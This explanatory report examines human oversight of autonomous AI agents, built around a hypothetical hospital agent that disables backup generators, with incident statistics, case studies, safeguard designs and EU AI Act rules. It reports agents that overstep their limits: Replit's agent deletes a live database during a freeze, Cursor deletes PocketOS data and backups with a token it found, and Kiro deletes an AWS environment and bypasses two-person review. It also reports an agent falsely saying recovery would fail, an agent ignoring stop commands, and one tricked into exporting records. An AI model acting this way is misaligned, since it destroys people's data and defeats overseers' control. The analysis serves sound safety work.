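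The order in which plants disconnected is important evidence in a cascade. If plant A disconnected first, it may have raised the voltage at plant B, but not if B disconnected first. Álvaro de la Puente, an engineer interviewed in Science Media Centre Spain's *Final blackout report by European operators*, considers the blackout report technically sound but not a definitive reconstruction of every detail. Several kinds of evidence, including the panel's simulations, support the main explanation, so it does not depend on the missing records.

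It also matters who investigates and why. Experts from two unaffected grid companies led the Spanish panel, but its members included staff of the Spanish and Portuguese operators, and it did not set out to assign blame. The SEC was enforcing a rule about trading controls, so its order covers the missing controls in much more detail than the technicians' thinking. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

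The hospital's AI agent logged every change with its time, a more complete record than some Spanish power plants kept. An investigator could establish within minutes that the agent disabled the generators on day 3. The technician's paper log would show three ignored warnings, and the report might then be easy to write. It would be much harder to find out how many times in the previous ten years the same lamp had been lit because of planned maintenance and the technician had been right to ignore it.

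## Records of AI agents in use

Official investigators write long reports on blackouts and plane crashes, but when an AI agent deletes a company's data, the public record is usually a complaint posted by the customer, a reply from the software supplier, and news stories based on the two. Two public repositories collect such stories, and researchers have started to look for patterns in them.

### What went wrong in 695 incidents

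In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) searched the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database, which together held 3,754 records in June 2026. They kept 695 incidents in which an AI system in real use failed in its dealings with people. The incidents date from 2016 to 2026 and range from chatbots that posed as licensed therapists to an agent that wiped a disk partition while clearing one project's temporary files.

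The researchers then sorted the incidents by autonomy. They counted it as low if the user took part in every step, as in a conversation with a chatbot, and high if the AI system took the lead while the user delegated, approved or watched. Only the 242 high-autonomy incidents involve AI systems that resemble the hospital's agent. The researchers derived 12 failure modes from the incident descriptions, and one incident can belong to several.

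| Failure mode | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| People do not know that they are dealing with an AI, or in what role | 63 | 25 |
| People cannot tell where information came from | 184 | 40 |
| People cannot see what the AI is doing | 19 | 19 |
| People cannot easily pause, redirect or limit the AI | 45 | 36 |
| The AI does more than the user asked | 170 | 91 |
| Nobody notices an error before it affects something else | 114 | 38 |
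| People see the problem but have no time to stop it ("no timely intervention") | 6 | 54 |
| People try to stop the AI or take over, and fail ("intervention or handoff failure") | 25 | 17 |
| People cannot undo or correct the harm | 22 | 20 |
| The AI's behaviour drifts over time | 43 | 13 |
| Permission given for one purpose spreads to others | 16 | 28 |
| People come to depend on the AI too much | 49 | 5 |

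All 12 modes occurred at both levels of autonomy. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly a result of their method, because they defined the modes using mostly low-autonomy incidents.

The same kind of failure can be easier or harder for the people affected to detect. The consulting firm Deloitte delivered a report to an Australian government department with invented references and a made-up court quotation. Readers could check the references, and an academic spotted the fabrications after publication. An agent from the software company Lovable wrote a login check with its logic reversed, so it admitted the people it should have blocked. More than 170 applications went online with that flaw, and their users never saw the code.

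The hospital's failure would belong in the category of errors that nobody noticed in time. The count for that category is probably far too low, since it includes only errors that somebody eventually noticed. If the storm had missed the hospital and a technician had turned the switches back in the spring without reporting the problem, no repository would have recorded it.

### Too late to stop, or impossible to stop

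The category "no timely intervention" makes up 22% of the high-autonomy incidents and about 1% of the others. In these incidents, the intervention window W from the earlier formula was shorter than any possible delay D. At one financial services firm, somebody used a request that looked like routine administration to trick an agent into exporting 45,000 customer records. Nobody had to approve the export, and the system logged it only after the data had gone.

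Some of the gap between 22% and 1% comes from the definitions, because an agent that works alone between instructions has more chances to finish something harmful before anyone sees it. In most of the low-autonomy cases, the output reached its audience as soon as the system produced it. For example, an Apple notification announced the winner of a darts championship before the final took place.

In "intervention or handoff failure", people have time to respond but their response does not work. A director of AI alignment at Meta watched an agent built with the software OpenClaw start deleting emails from her inbox. She told it several times from her phone to stop, but it carried on until she reached her computer and shut down the program. By then it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails.

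She noticed the problem, understood it and decided what to do almost at once, so nearly all of the delay was in the last part of the formula, T(act). She sent her commands through the same channel as her ordinary instructions, and the agent did not obey them. Staff at an Australian telecoms company had similar trouble with a bot that kept sending technicians to jobs by mistake, because stopping the bot could not recall technicians who were already on the road.

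These two modes need different remedies. A better stop button would have saved many of the emails, but it would not have protected the 45,000 customer records.

### Why incident counts are not failure rates

The number of incidents in a repository depends on three things:

recorded incidents = tasks × failure rate × share of failures reported

Suppose users give agent A a million tasks and agent B ten million. A causes harm once in 10,000 tasks and B once in 100,000, so each causes harm 100 times. If the press reports 30% of B's failures because B is famous, but only 10% of A's, B will have 30 recorded incidents and A will have 10. Judged by the number of recorded incidents, A would look three times safer than B, although it is ten times more likely to cause harm on any given task.

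Nobody has published all three numbers for real agents. Wang and colleagues therefore warn against using their counts to measure how common each failure is. They expect the repositories to overrepresent severe cases, consumer products and stories from the English-language press. The high-autonomy incidents are also mostly recent, so comparing the two columns partly means comparing old systems with new ones.

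The researchers checked a random sample of 280 records that their search had passed over and found that 23 were relevant. At that rate, the search missed about 230 incidents in the two repositories, or roughly a quarter of the total.

The repositories also have gaps. One had 20 incidents with "agent" in the title and the other had 16, but only six were in both. Ecologists use overlaps like this to estimate animal populations. If the two repositories collected incidents independently, the total would be about 20 × 16 / 6 = 53, compared with the 30 they hold together. The real total is probably higher, because both repositories are likely to include well-known incidents and miss obscure ones. Even that total would exclude incidents that nobody made public.

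A collection like this is still good evidence that a kind of failure can happen. It also gives designers a list of things to test, but a hospital cannot use it to estimate how likely its own agent is to go wrong next month.

### Replit: a freeze that did not hold

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out a Replit agent that builds software from plain-language instructions. Although he had put a freeze on all changes, the agent deleted the live database, including data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025).

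The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that restoring the database would not work. Lemkin tried it and recovered the data. The false claim could have done more lasting harm than the deletion, since a less persistent user would have given up. An agent that has just made a serious mistake is a poor source of advice on whether the damage can be repaired. Lemkin later said that he should have challenged what the agent told him.

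The agent also wrote that it had panicked when its database queries came back empty. Many news stories quoted this explanation, but it is weak evidence of why the agent acted as it did. A language model can produce a plausible account of its behaviour afterwards whether or not the account is true. The earlier tests with hints showed that even reasoning written before an answer can leave out what influenced that answer.

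Most of the details come from Lemkin's posts, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and called the deletion unacceptable. Replit began separating live databases from test databases automatically and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. Masad also promised to investigate what had happened, according to NDTV.

### Amazon: the tool or the permissions

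The cause of the second incident is disputed. In December 2025, Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, was working on a system belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business. The Financial Times later reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that engineers had let Kiro make changes and that it had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". The result was a 13-hour interruption. GeekWire reported both this account and Amazon's reply.

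Amazon denies that this was an AI failure. It blames user error, specifically a role with the wrong permissions, and argues that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It says the event affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer asked about it. An AWS spokesperson told The Stack that, by default, Kiro requests authorisation before every action, and that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected.

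The two accounts are more compatible than their tone suggests. Excessive permissions can explain how Kiro was able to delete the environment, but not why it did, and Amazon's statement leaves out that decision. An engineer with the same permissions could have done the same thing, but an engineer asked to fix a fault in a live system might well have hesitated before deleting it.

Wang and colleagues add that AWS normally required two people to approve changes to live systems, but Kiro bypassed this check because it worked with the engineer's access. Amazon says it has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which suggests that the earlier check had a gap.

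Both sides have reasons to slant their accounts. Amazon sells Kiro to its customers, and the newspaper's sources were anonymous. Amazon told Reuters that the event was brief, as The Standard reported, but its public statement gives no duration, so the 13-hour figure depends on the newspaper's sources. Wang and colleagues repeat the report of a second outage, but Amazon denies that it affected AWS, and a spokesperson told GeekWire that it happened elsewhere in the company. A repository built from news stories will contain disputed claims like this one.

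The choice of label can also matter inside a company. According to Fortune (2026), internal Amazon documents about a separate series of incidents at first listed changes made with generative AI as a factor, but someone removed the reference before the meeting to discuss the incidents. Amazon says AI was involved in only one of them and did not cause it.

### PocketOS: the backups went too

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations and payments. Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and the backups in nine seconds. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to April 24, 2026.

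The company's founder, Jer Crane, described the sequence about 30 hours later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it found mismatched login details. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. This required an access token, which the agent found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, without realising that it could also delete data.

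An AI agent deleted a Railway volume with one command. The volume held live data, and Railway kept the volume's backups inside it. The project's rules told the agent not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them.

Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, but this was too late to prevent the deletion. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. The outage lasted more than 30 hours, according to Farrant (2026), in *AI coding assistant wipes company's entire database and then writes an apology*.

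Railway recovered the database after Crane's post, although the command had also made the ordinary backups look unavailable. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says PocketOS has all its data back. Railway keeps separate copies at another site in case of disasters, but Abdelwahab does not say whether the recovered data came from there.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether narrower tokens were available. Crane says that every Railway token gives full control and that customers have asked for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed, but admits that the setup process did not make the choice clear. Either way, the agent held a token with far more power than the token's original purpose required.

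| | PocketOS | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| What people used every day | Live database | Grid supply |
| Means of recovery | Backups on the same volume | Three emergency generators |
| How the agent could reach it | A token with access to the whole account | Remote control of every generator |
| What the agent took away | The database and its backups | Only the generators |
| When people noticed | Within ten minutes | When the grid failed, 24 days later |
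| What was left | Data that Railway could still recover | Batteries, for about five minutes |

In both cases the agent had access to the backup systems, so they gave no protection against the agent itself. PocketOS had backups in case its database was damaged, and the hospital had three generators in case an engine failed. Railway was eventually able to help PocketOS because it still had data that the agent's command had not destroyed.

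The hospital's version of the failure is more dangerous in one respect, because it is harder to notice. PocketOS lost its database and backups together, so it knew immediately. If an agent told to cut storage costs had deleted only the backups, the software would have kept working and the bill would have fallen. Nobody would have had a reason to check the backups until the database next failed.

Railway has since made any deletion by this route reversible for 48 hours (*Undoable volume deletes*, 2026). Its website already had that delay for people who deleted data by hand. The change lengthens the intervention window from nothing to two days. That would have given Crane ample time, but it would have been too short at the hospital, where the technician first saw the warning lamps five days after the agent acted.

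### How developers supervise their agents

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) describes everyday supervision rather than the worst cases seen in accidents. It draws on interviews with 17 developers who use coding agents at work, most of them daily.

The developers put much of their effort in before the agent started work. They wrote standing instructions, listed what the agent must never delete, drafted plans with it and broke big jobs into small ones. They reviewed the result afterwards but rarely watched the agent work, and most never made a point of reading its reasoning. Some noticed trouble only because a task was taking unusually long. Correcting an agent halfway through often failed, so one developer would stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

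Reviewing an agent's work afterwards is reasonable for small coding tasks, where a mistake stays in a draft until somebody accepts it, but it is a poor way to supervise an agent that acts on live equipment, because the harm may be done before the review.

Even the reviews relied on shortcuts. Dhanorkar and colleagues found four, and each would have missed the generators:

| Shortcut | How it could fail at the hospital |
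|---|---|
| Check the agent's plan and assume that it followed the plan | A plan to "reduce standby consumption" looks sensible |
| Accept the work if it passes the tests | The test measures energy use, which fell |
| Skim the output for anything odd | Three lines among hundreds do not stand out |
| Trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects | An operator who knows little about generators has no basis for an objection |

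The researchers attribute these shortcuts to the workload rather than to laziness. An agent can write more code than anyone has time to read, and each correction requires another review because the agent may have changed something else. One participant read and approved every line of software that other systems depended on, while others checked much less when building prototypes.

Several developers also found the agent's code harder to understand than their own. One spent a long time changing a font size. Another released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that the code "looked legit". Reviewing code without knowing the language is a fairly clear case of supervising an agent without the necessary skill.

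Twelve of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and the interviews took place in July and August 2025, which is a long time ago given how fast coding agents change. The participants were also experienced enthusiasts with generous computing budgets. Less expert users probably check less, but these interviews cannot establish that.

### Approval fatigue

Many agents ask for permission before they act. People who see such requests all day tend to stop reading them closely, which researchers call approval fatigue. The hospital's operator would need 15 hours to review 300 changes a day carefully, as calculated earlier. At five seconds each, the review would take 25 minutes, but the operator would have time to read only one line per change and could not find out what it means.

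The share of requests that people approve can be a misleading measure of how carefully they review them. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful. A perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests, and somebody who clicked "yes" without looking would approve 100%. A manager who saw only a month of these figures could not tell which reviewer was which. The number of times people interrupt an agent is also ambiguous, since few interruptions could mean either that the agent works well or that nobody is watching.

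Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest better signs that reviewers are not checking requests carefully: review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same, and review times that do not rise for more complicated actions. The most direct test is to plant known errors among the requests and count how many the reviewer catches. If the hospital had added a fake request to disable a fire pump to the list each week, it would soon have known whether anybody was reading it. Mitchell and colleagues caution that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to score well without supervising any better.

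Amazon's case shows another weakness of approval requests. Kiro asks for permission by default, but users decide which actions it may take without asking, and those who tire of approving requests have an incentive to allow more.

### Does overseeing an agent weaken the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues make the stronger claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that tests before release cannot cover everything a flexible agent might do, so somebody has to judge its actions while it runs. That person needs attention, knowledge of the job and an accurate picture of what the agent is doing. But people lose skill at work they hand over, as Bainbridge argued about plant operators, and approving requests for long periods wears down their attention.

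Mitchell and colleagues then describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train AI systems on people's reactions, including what they approve. A tired person tends to approve a plan that is fluent, confident and easy to skim. If developers count those approvals as successes, training will favour agents that produce such plans, which makes careful review even less likely. This can happen without anyone intending it. The paper does not report a case of this loop.

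Their evidence for the decline itself is mixed. It includes users' own reports of fading skills and wandering attention, research on older automation, and a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, a task very different from supervising an agent. The interviews with developers are more relevant, and the paper cites them repeatedly, but Passi is an author of both works, so they are not entirely independent.

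The slogan also confuses weaker skill, which comes from lack of practice, with weaker attention, which comes from monotony. A developer who supervises an agent in the morning and writes code by hand in the afternoon might keep the skill and still supervise carelessly. The argument does not explain much about the hospital either. The operator only needed a reason to open the list, since seeing that a hospital should not disable its generators took no rare skill.

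Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections, one of which is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, and that the effects are smaller than the paper suggests. They reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, whereas an agent asks a person to authorise actions in the middle of a plan already under way. They also think agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. Authorising these actions is harder than judging search results, but that does not show that people cannot learn to do it. Long-term studies of people who supervise agents would be better evidence than either side's analogies.

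Others argue that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. According to the paper, these would help, but a tired person may not read an explanation, and a persuasive one can increase misplaced trust. The experiments described earlier partly support this, since explanations helped people in some and hurt them in others. Better displays also cannot fix shifts that are too long or supervisors who do not know the job.

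The most ambitious objection is that well-aligned AI systems will not need human supervision. Mitchell and colleagues answer that this relies on advances nobody has demonstrated, while laws and safety rules require supervision now. They add that training on the preferences of worn-out people would reward the wrong behaviour. They also note that developers increasingly replace human feedback with feedback from AI systems, which they take as a sign that people are losing their power to correct the systems. That may be right, but it weakens their argument about worn-out people's preferences, which applies only as long as human approvals shape the training.

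### AI in grid control rooms

The agents in these records worked mostly on software. In grid control rooms, the AI tools described earlier, such as GridOptions, only give advice. A person who knows the grid has to accept bad advice before it can do damage, while an agent with direct control can do damage before anyone checks its decision. The three deletions are therefore a better guide to what direct control might bring than anything that has happened with GridOptions.

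Investigators did not trace any of the blackouts in the previous section to an AI agent, and none of the examples that Wang and colleagues discuss is a power failure. This is only mildly reassuring. If ten control rooms had each let an agent run equipment for a year without a failure, the chance of a failure could still be as high as 26% per control room per year. Showing that failures are rare would take far more experience than that.

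An agent's part in a failure could also go unrecorded. After a storm like the one in the example, investigators would probably report at first that three generators failed to start because their controls were not in automatic. This is a familiar fault, usually explained by a technician forgetting to turn a switch back. The failure would be counted as a maintenance error unless somebody checked the agent's log for day 3.

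## Safeguards, rules and how well they have been tested

Nearly every safeguard that could have helped the hospital works before the storm, either by stopping the agent from disabling the generators or by exposing the fault during the 24 days that followed. Few safeguards can help once the power fails, because exit lighting needs power within ten seconds. Many of these measures are ordinary engineering. Two designs made for AI agents have also been tested publicly and in detail, one in Google's cooling control and the other in a competition in which agents had to call for help before they failed.

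### Keeping the agent away from the generators

The simplest safeguard is to give the agent no way to change emergency equipment. If its account on the campus control system cannot write to the generator controls, the command on day 3 fails regardless of the agent's objective or its estimate of how rare outages are.

An interlock, a device or program outside the agent that blocks forbidden actions, is more flexible. Here it would block any command that takes a generator out of automatic mode without a maintenance booking. Its position outside the agent is important. PocketOS had only a written rule against destructive commands, and nothing between the agent and the database enforced it.

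Designers can also let the AI propose actions and leave people to carry them out. GridOptions, the congestion tool in TenneT's control room, works only this way, with operators in full control, according to *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*. This arrangement takes an operator's time on every action, so it suits a few important decisions better than 300 changes a day.

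A list of permitted settings is safer than a list of forbidden ones. Whoever set up the hospital's agent did not think of the generators, so either list would have omitted them. The agent could then have disabled them if it had a list of forbidden settings, but not if it was limited to permitted ones (chillers, fans, office lighting).

Both kinds of list depend on correct labels. Somebody may well permit the agent to control the mislabelled generator heater from the earlier example, and an interlock on the generator controls will not detect when the heater is switched off.

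### Limits on range, rate and timing

Limiting how far or how fast an agent can act makes its errors smaller. In RAND's simulated game, occasional very large moves caused the damage, not speed. Grid2Op, the simulator behind a series of AI competitions on running power grids, limits both the size and the speed of an agent's actions. According to the survey *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, an agent can by default rearrange one substation and switch one line every five minutes, and must then wait before changing the same equipment again. Most agents in the survey also act only when a line nears its limit, often at about 95% of that limit.

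A hospital could limit an agent to disabling one generator a month. Under that limit, the technician would have found one lamp lit instead of three on day 8, and two generators would have started on day 27.

Another option is to delay every change to important equipment, say by 48 hours. The length of the delay then matters less than what happens if nobody responds. In the generator example, the operator never opened the list, so a change that goes ahead by default would still take the generators out of automatic mode, on day 5 instead of day 3. If unapproved changes lapsed instead, the generators would stay in automatic mode.

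Doing nothing can also be unsafe. *Fault Detection for agents on power grid topology optimization* (Lehna, Hassouna and colleagues, 2024) ran three agents through 1,662 week-long scenarios on a simulated grid, ten times each. An agent that never acted failed in about 99% of the runs, and two trained agents failed in about 70%. The simulation includes deliberate attacks on power lines, so these rates are a poor guide to real grids, but they show why a grid operator cannot make every action wait for approval.

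Rollback returns settings to an earlier state, and shutdown stops the agent from acting further. Somebody has to notice the problem before either can be used. Rollback on day 4 would have put the generators back in automatic mode within seconds, but if the heaters had also been off, the engines would have needed time to warm up.

### Tests and alarms that bypass the agent

An independent test of the generators detects the fault regardless of who caused it. If tests are 30 days apart and a fault begins at a random time between them, it goes undetected for 15 days on average. At 1.5 outages a year, the chance that an outage occurs before the fault is found is about 6%. Weekly tests would reduce the average to 3.5 days and the chance to about 1.4%.

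A generator test has to begin the way a real outage does, with the transfer switch detecting a loss of power. Starting the engine by hand shows that it works, but not that it would have started by itself. Extra tests also carry risks, because a generator can fail during a test or stay out of automatic mode afterwards.

A "not in automatic" alarm in the control room can alert staff to the fault within minutes. If they correct it within an hour, the chance falls to the 0.02% calculated earlier. But alarms can fail silently, as FirstEnergy's did in Ohio in 2003. Engineers can reduce this danger by wiring the alarm to sound when the signal from the generator disappears, not only when it indicates a fault.

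These percentages were calculated, not measured in a hospital trial. They apply only if somebody responds to the alarm, which is the assumption that most needs testing.

### Google's cooling control

In 2016, Google and its AI company DeepMind gave data centre operators a program that recommended cooling settings. The operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether they could get similar energy savings without doing it by hand. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the resulting AI system, which controls the cooling directly. People may therefore ask to be less involved when approving an AI's actions becomes a chore.

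Every five minutes, the system reads thousands of sensors and predicts how different combinations of settings would affect energy use. It discards unsafe actions and any in which it has low confidence, then chooses the most efficient of the rest. The AI checks its choice against a list of limits that the operators wrote, and the data centre's control system checks it again against its own limits. If the AI breaks a limit, the plant switches smoothly to the older rule-based controls. Operators can make the same switch at any time.

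Google also limited the AI to a narrower operating range than it might have, and accepted smaller savings in return. Savings still grew from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later. These figures compare the AI with the plants' past performance, so weather or equipment changes could explain part of the savings. Gamble and Gao do not report how often the safeguards took effect, so the deployment is better evidence that a restricted agent can save energy than that any particular restriction keeps it safe.

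Later experiments made a fairer comparison. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes tests run with Trane, a building controls company, at two cooling plants. One served a university, and the other served shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. For three months at each site, the AI and Trane's rule-based controller ran the plant on alternate days. The researchers excluded the two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar weather and cooling demand.

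The AI saved 9% at the university and 13% at the other site. Trane's controller had been tuned up for the experiment, so an average building might save more. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that two field experiments are not the same as a broad, lasting rollout.

The agent could change only 12 settings, such as the temperature of the chilled water and the number of pumps running. It had to obey 59 limits on those settings, which a program can enforce with certainty because it can check a setting before sending it. Another 24 limits applied to later sensor readings, which the agent could only predict. It kept an action only if

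μ + α × σ ≤ u

where μ is the average prediction of ten neural networks, σ is the spread between their predictions, u is the limit, and α sets how cautious the agent is (1 in these experiments). If the limit is 45°F, a prediction of 44°F passes with a spread of 0.5°F but fails with a spread of 1.5°F. The agent therefore kept further from a limit when it was less sure.

The plant returned to the rule-based controller when no action passed every check or when the agent broke a limit by more than a set tolerance. An operator at the building had to flip a switch before AI control could begin, and either the researchers or Trane could end it.

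The limits were hard to write. Building managers could easily recognise an unacceptable situation, but they could not list every one in advance. Some of their limits conflicted and left the agent with no permitted action. Others were so tight that even the rule-based controller broke them. The researchers found many of these problems by comparing the two controllers' choices, then worked with Trane to correct them. The AI kept sensor readings within the limits most of the time, about as often as the rule-based controller did.

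The training data caused a less obvious problem. The old controller had nearly always done the same things in the same conditions, so the agent's model learned to predict energy use without considering the agent's actions. Ordinary accuracy scores did not reveal this, but the engineers found it by checking the model against known facts, such as that two chillers use more energy than one when there is little to cool. A hospital whose generators have always been in automatic mode would similarly have no data on what happens when they are disabled. Before giving an agent access to the generators, the hospital's engineers could check what its model predicts for an outage with all three disabled.

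The experiments were too short for Luo and colleagues to test each safeguard separately, so the evidence supports the combination.

Some newer work favours limits that do not depend on the agent's objective. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) describes a cooling agent that learned by imitating an existing controller, with a further step that corrected its unsafe choices. The agent broke temperature limits far less often than agents that only had penalties in their objectives, and it still saved substantial power. The imitation may partly explain these results. The same review finds that evidence from real use has not kept up with the algorithms, but *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites a 2025 report of 14% to 21% savings in a working data centre.

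*LC-Opt* (2025) proposes introducing cooling agents cautiously, in stages. Engineers would develop the limits in simulation, test the agent with real hardware, and then run it in "shadow mode", where it receives live data but its decisions are only logged. It would then control a non-critical part of the site under supervision. The paper does not test this plan, but shadow mode would have suited the hospital. The log for day 3 would have contained three commands to disable generators, which a simple search for commands to emergency equipment would have found.

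### Agents that must warn before they fail

A cooling plant can go back to its old controls, but a power grid in trouble may need a person to find a better solution, and that person must be warned in time. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition that tested whether AI agents can give such warnings.

Each agent ran a simulated grid through 24 week-long scenarios. About once a day, an opponent disconnected a power line for two to eight hours. The agent failed if any customers lost power. If it predicted that it might fail, it could send the operator an alarm naming one of three areas of the grid.

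To stop agents from sending alarms constantly, the organisers gave the imaginary operator an "attention budget". Each alarm used one unit, and the budget grew by 1.5 units a day up to a maximum of three. An agent could therefore send three alarms in a row but then had to wait most of a day to send another.

The ideal alarm came 35 minutes before the failure. Alarms sent more than an hour ahead did not count, nor did those sent in the last ten minutes, because an operator would have no time to study the problem. An agent scored 100 points for avoiding failure, up to 100 for failing after a valid alarm, and −200 for failing without one. These points made up 30% of the total score, and the rest was based on the cost of running the grid.

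| | Best agent | Second-best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks completed without a failure | 16 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| Failures that followed a valid alarm | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Alarms sent per day | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Share of time with too little budget for an alarm | 1.5% | 10% |

The agents missed seven failures in total. In six, the nearest alarm came ten minutes before the failure, just too late to count. In the seventh, it came 75 minutes before, and the agent then ran out of budget. So the agents usually detected the danger, but often after the intervention window had closed. They were worse at locating it. The published scores imply that only one of the nine valid alarms named the right area. Guessing would have got about three right, though a difference that small could be chance.

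Marot and colleagues also tested a simple rule that sent an alarm whenever one line was out of service and another was overloaded. With an agent that never acted, the rule gave a valid alarm in 14 of 24 scenarios. With a more capable agent, it did so in only 10, because many of its alarms were for overloads the agent could solve, and the remaining failures were harder to foresee. Simulating the loss of other lines in advance raised the results to 21 and 13. Upgrading an agent may therefore make an existing alarm less effective.

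No person acted as the operator in the competition. It measured whether an alarm came at a useful time, but not whether somebody who received it could have saved the grid.

In a 2023 edition of the competition, agents had to warn of any line failure in the next hour that they might not be able to handle. Artelys' *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024) reports that the company's own agent scored 61 for its warnings, ahead of its two closest rivals at 49 and 47. Because the rules had changed since 2021, these scores do not show how much agents had improved.

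The warning can also come from a separate program. Lehna and colleagues trained one on examples from their simulations, and it distinguished survival from coming failure 87% of the time. It was less reliable at giving early warnings, and 25 minutes before a failure it classified the situation as safe in 38% of cases. False alarms could also be a problem. A program that checks the grid every five minutes makes 288 predictions a day, so wrongly flagging even 5% of them would produce about 14 false alarms, compared with the 1.5 a day that the competition's budget allowed.

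About a tenth of the failures in that study came from the loss of one particular line, after which the grid collapsed within 15 minutes. An alarm sent after the line failed could not have given an operator the ideal 35 minutes. Someone would have had to make the grid less dependent on that line beforehand.

European researchers have since built failure prediction into an assistant for grid operators. Bessa (2026), in *AINETUS*, describes its parts but gives no results from operators. Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source* reports that anyone can now use the software.

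None of these warnings would have helped the hospital, where nothing was wrong by the agent's own objective.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, stay alert to automation bias, override its output, and stop it in a safe state.

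These duties do not apply yet. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the EU has postponed them to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system. The earlier date covers uses that the Act lists, such as safety components in the electricity supply. The later one covers AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

Even after those dates, the rule might not apply to an agent like the hospital's in Europe. The Act classifies AI systems largely by their intended use, and the hospital's agent was meant to save energy, not to keep anyone safe. Most AI agents fall under the Act's definition of an AI system, but Gardhouse and colleagues point out that this does not necessarily make them high-risk.

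Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require proof that a person can intervene in time. It sets no response time and requires no trial in which an operator has to catch an error. A stop button might satisfy part of the rule even if nobody had a reason to press it for 24 days. "Safe state" could also mean different things for the software and the building. An agent that halted cleanly on day 4 would have left the hospital without backup power. Gardhouse and colleagues consider the Act's approach to oversight a poor fit for agents meant to work mostly without people.

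In December 2025, CISA and government agencies in several other countries also issued principles for AI in operational technology, meaning the computers that control physical equipment. Several agencies published guidance on AI agents in May 2026. This advice can influence careful hospitals, but it does not require them to prove anything.

Older rules for electrical equipment are stricter about time. The ten-second rule for hospitals and PJM's 30-minute limit for rebalancing its grid both set a deadline, whether people or machines do the work.

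A rule for AI agents could work the same way. A hospital might have to run a timed drill in which an engineer uses the agent's account to take one generator out of automatic mode without telling the control room, and record how long the staff take to notice and correct it. The other generators would stay on standby, and the engineer would end the drill after a day if nobody had noticed.

### Where safeguards fall short

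Limits cover only hazards that somebody foresaw. Luo and colleagues gave their agent 83 limits for a single cooling plant and still had to revise them during the experiments. A hospital has far more equipment than a cooling plant. In *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) find similar gaps in research on power systems, vehicles and robots, high-performance computing, and communication networks. These include a lack of safety guarantees for changed conditions, too little monitoring while the agent runs, and inadequate human oversight.

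Lists of permitted actions block unforeseen actions as well as foreseen ones, which is a good argument for using them. They do not solve the whole problem, because a permitted action can have an unforeseen effect. For example, an agent allowed to adjust a storeroom's cooling could still spoil the medicines inside.

Safeguards can also fail when their information is wrong. Luo and colleagues describe a chiller whose own sensor read 2°F higher than the sensor in the pipe it fed. The limit of 45°F applied to the pipe, so the agent learned to set the chiller to 47°F. This saved energy and was safe as long as the pipe's sensor was accurate. If that sensor had been reading 2°F too low, the water would have been too warm even though the agent obeyed its limit.

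Adding a second safeguard helps less if both depend on the same information. Suppose an interlock misses one forbidden command in 100 and an alarm misses one fault in 20. If they fail independently, one command in 2,000 gets past both. But suppose a tenth of the interlock's failures come from errors in an equipment list that the alarm also uses, so the alarm misses them all too. About one command in 700 then gets past both, nearly three times as many. An alarm that takes its reading directly from the generator avoids these shared errors.

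The remaining objection is that barring an agent from touching the generators gives up a saving of $17,500 a year. The agent can still look for savings elsewhere on the campus, much as Google's agents saved energy within narrow limits. Restrictions do more harm when the forbidden action is sometimes necessary, as on a grid where lines are failing. There, it makes more sense to approve a set of emergency actions in advance than to make each one wait for approval.

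### The generators with safeguards in place

The table shows the safeguards applied to the original story and to two variations. In one, the agent switches off a mislabelled heater on each generator but leaves the generators in automatic mode. In the other, there is no agent, and a contractor leaves all three generators out of automatic mode.

| Safeguard | Agent disables the generators | Agent turns off mislabelled heaters | Contractor forgets the switches |
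|---|---|---|---|
| No permission to change emergency equipment | Prevents it | No help | No help |
| Interlock on the generator controls | Prevents it | No help | No help |
| No more than one generator disabled a month | Two generators still start | No help | No help |
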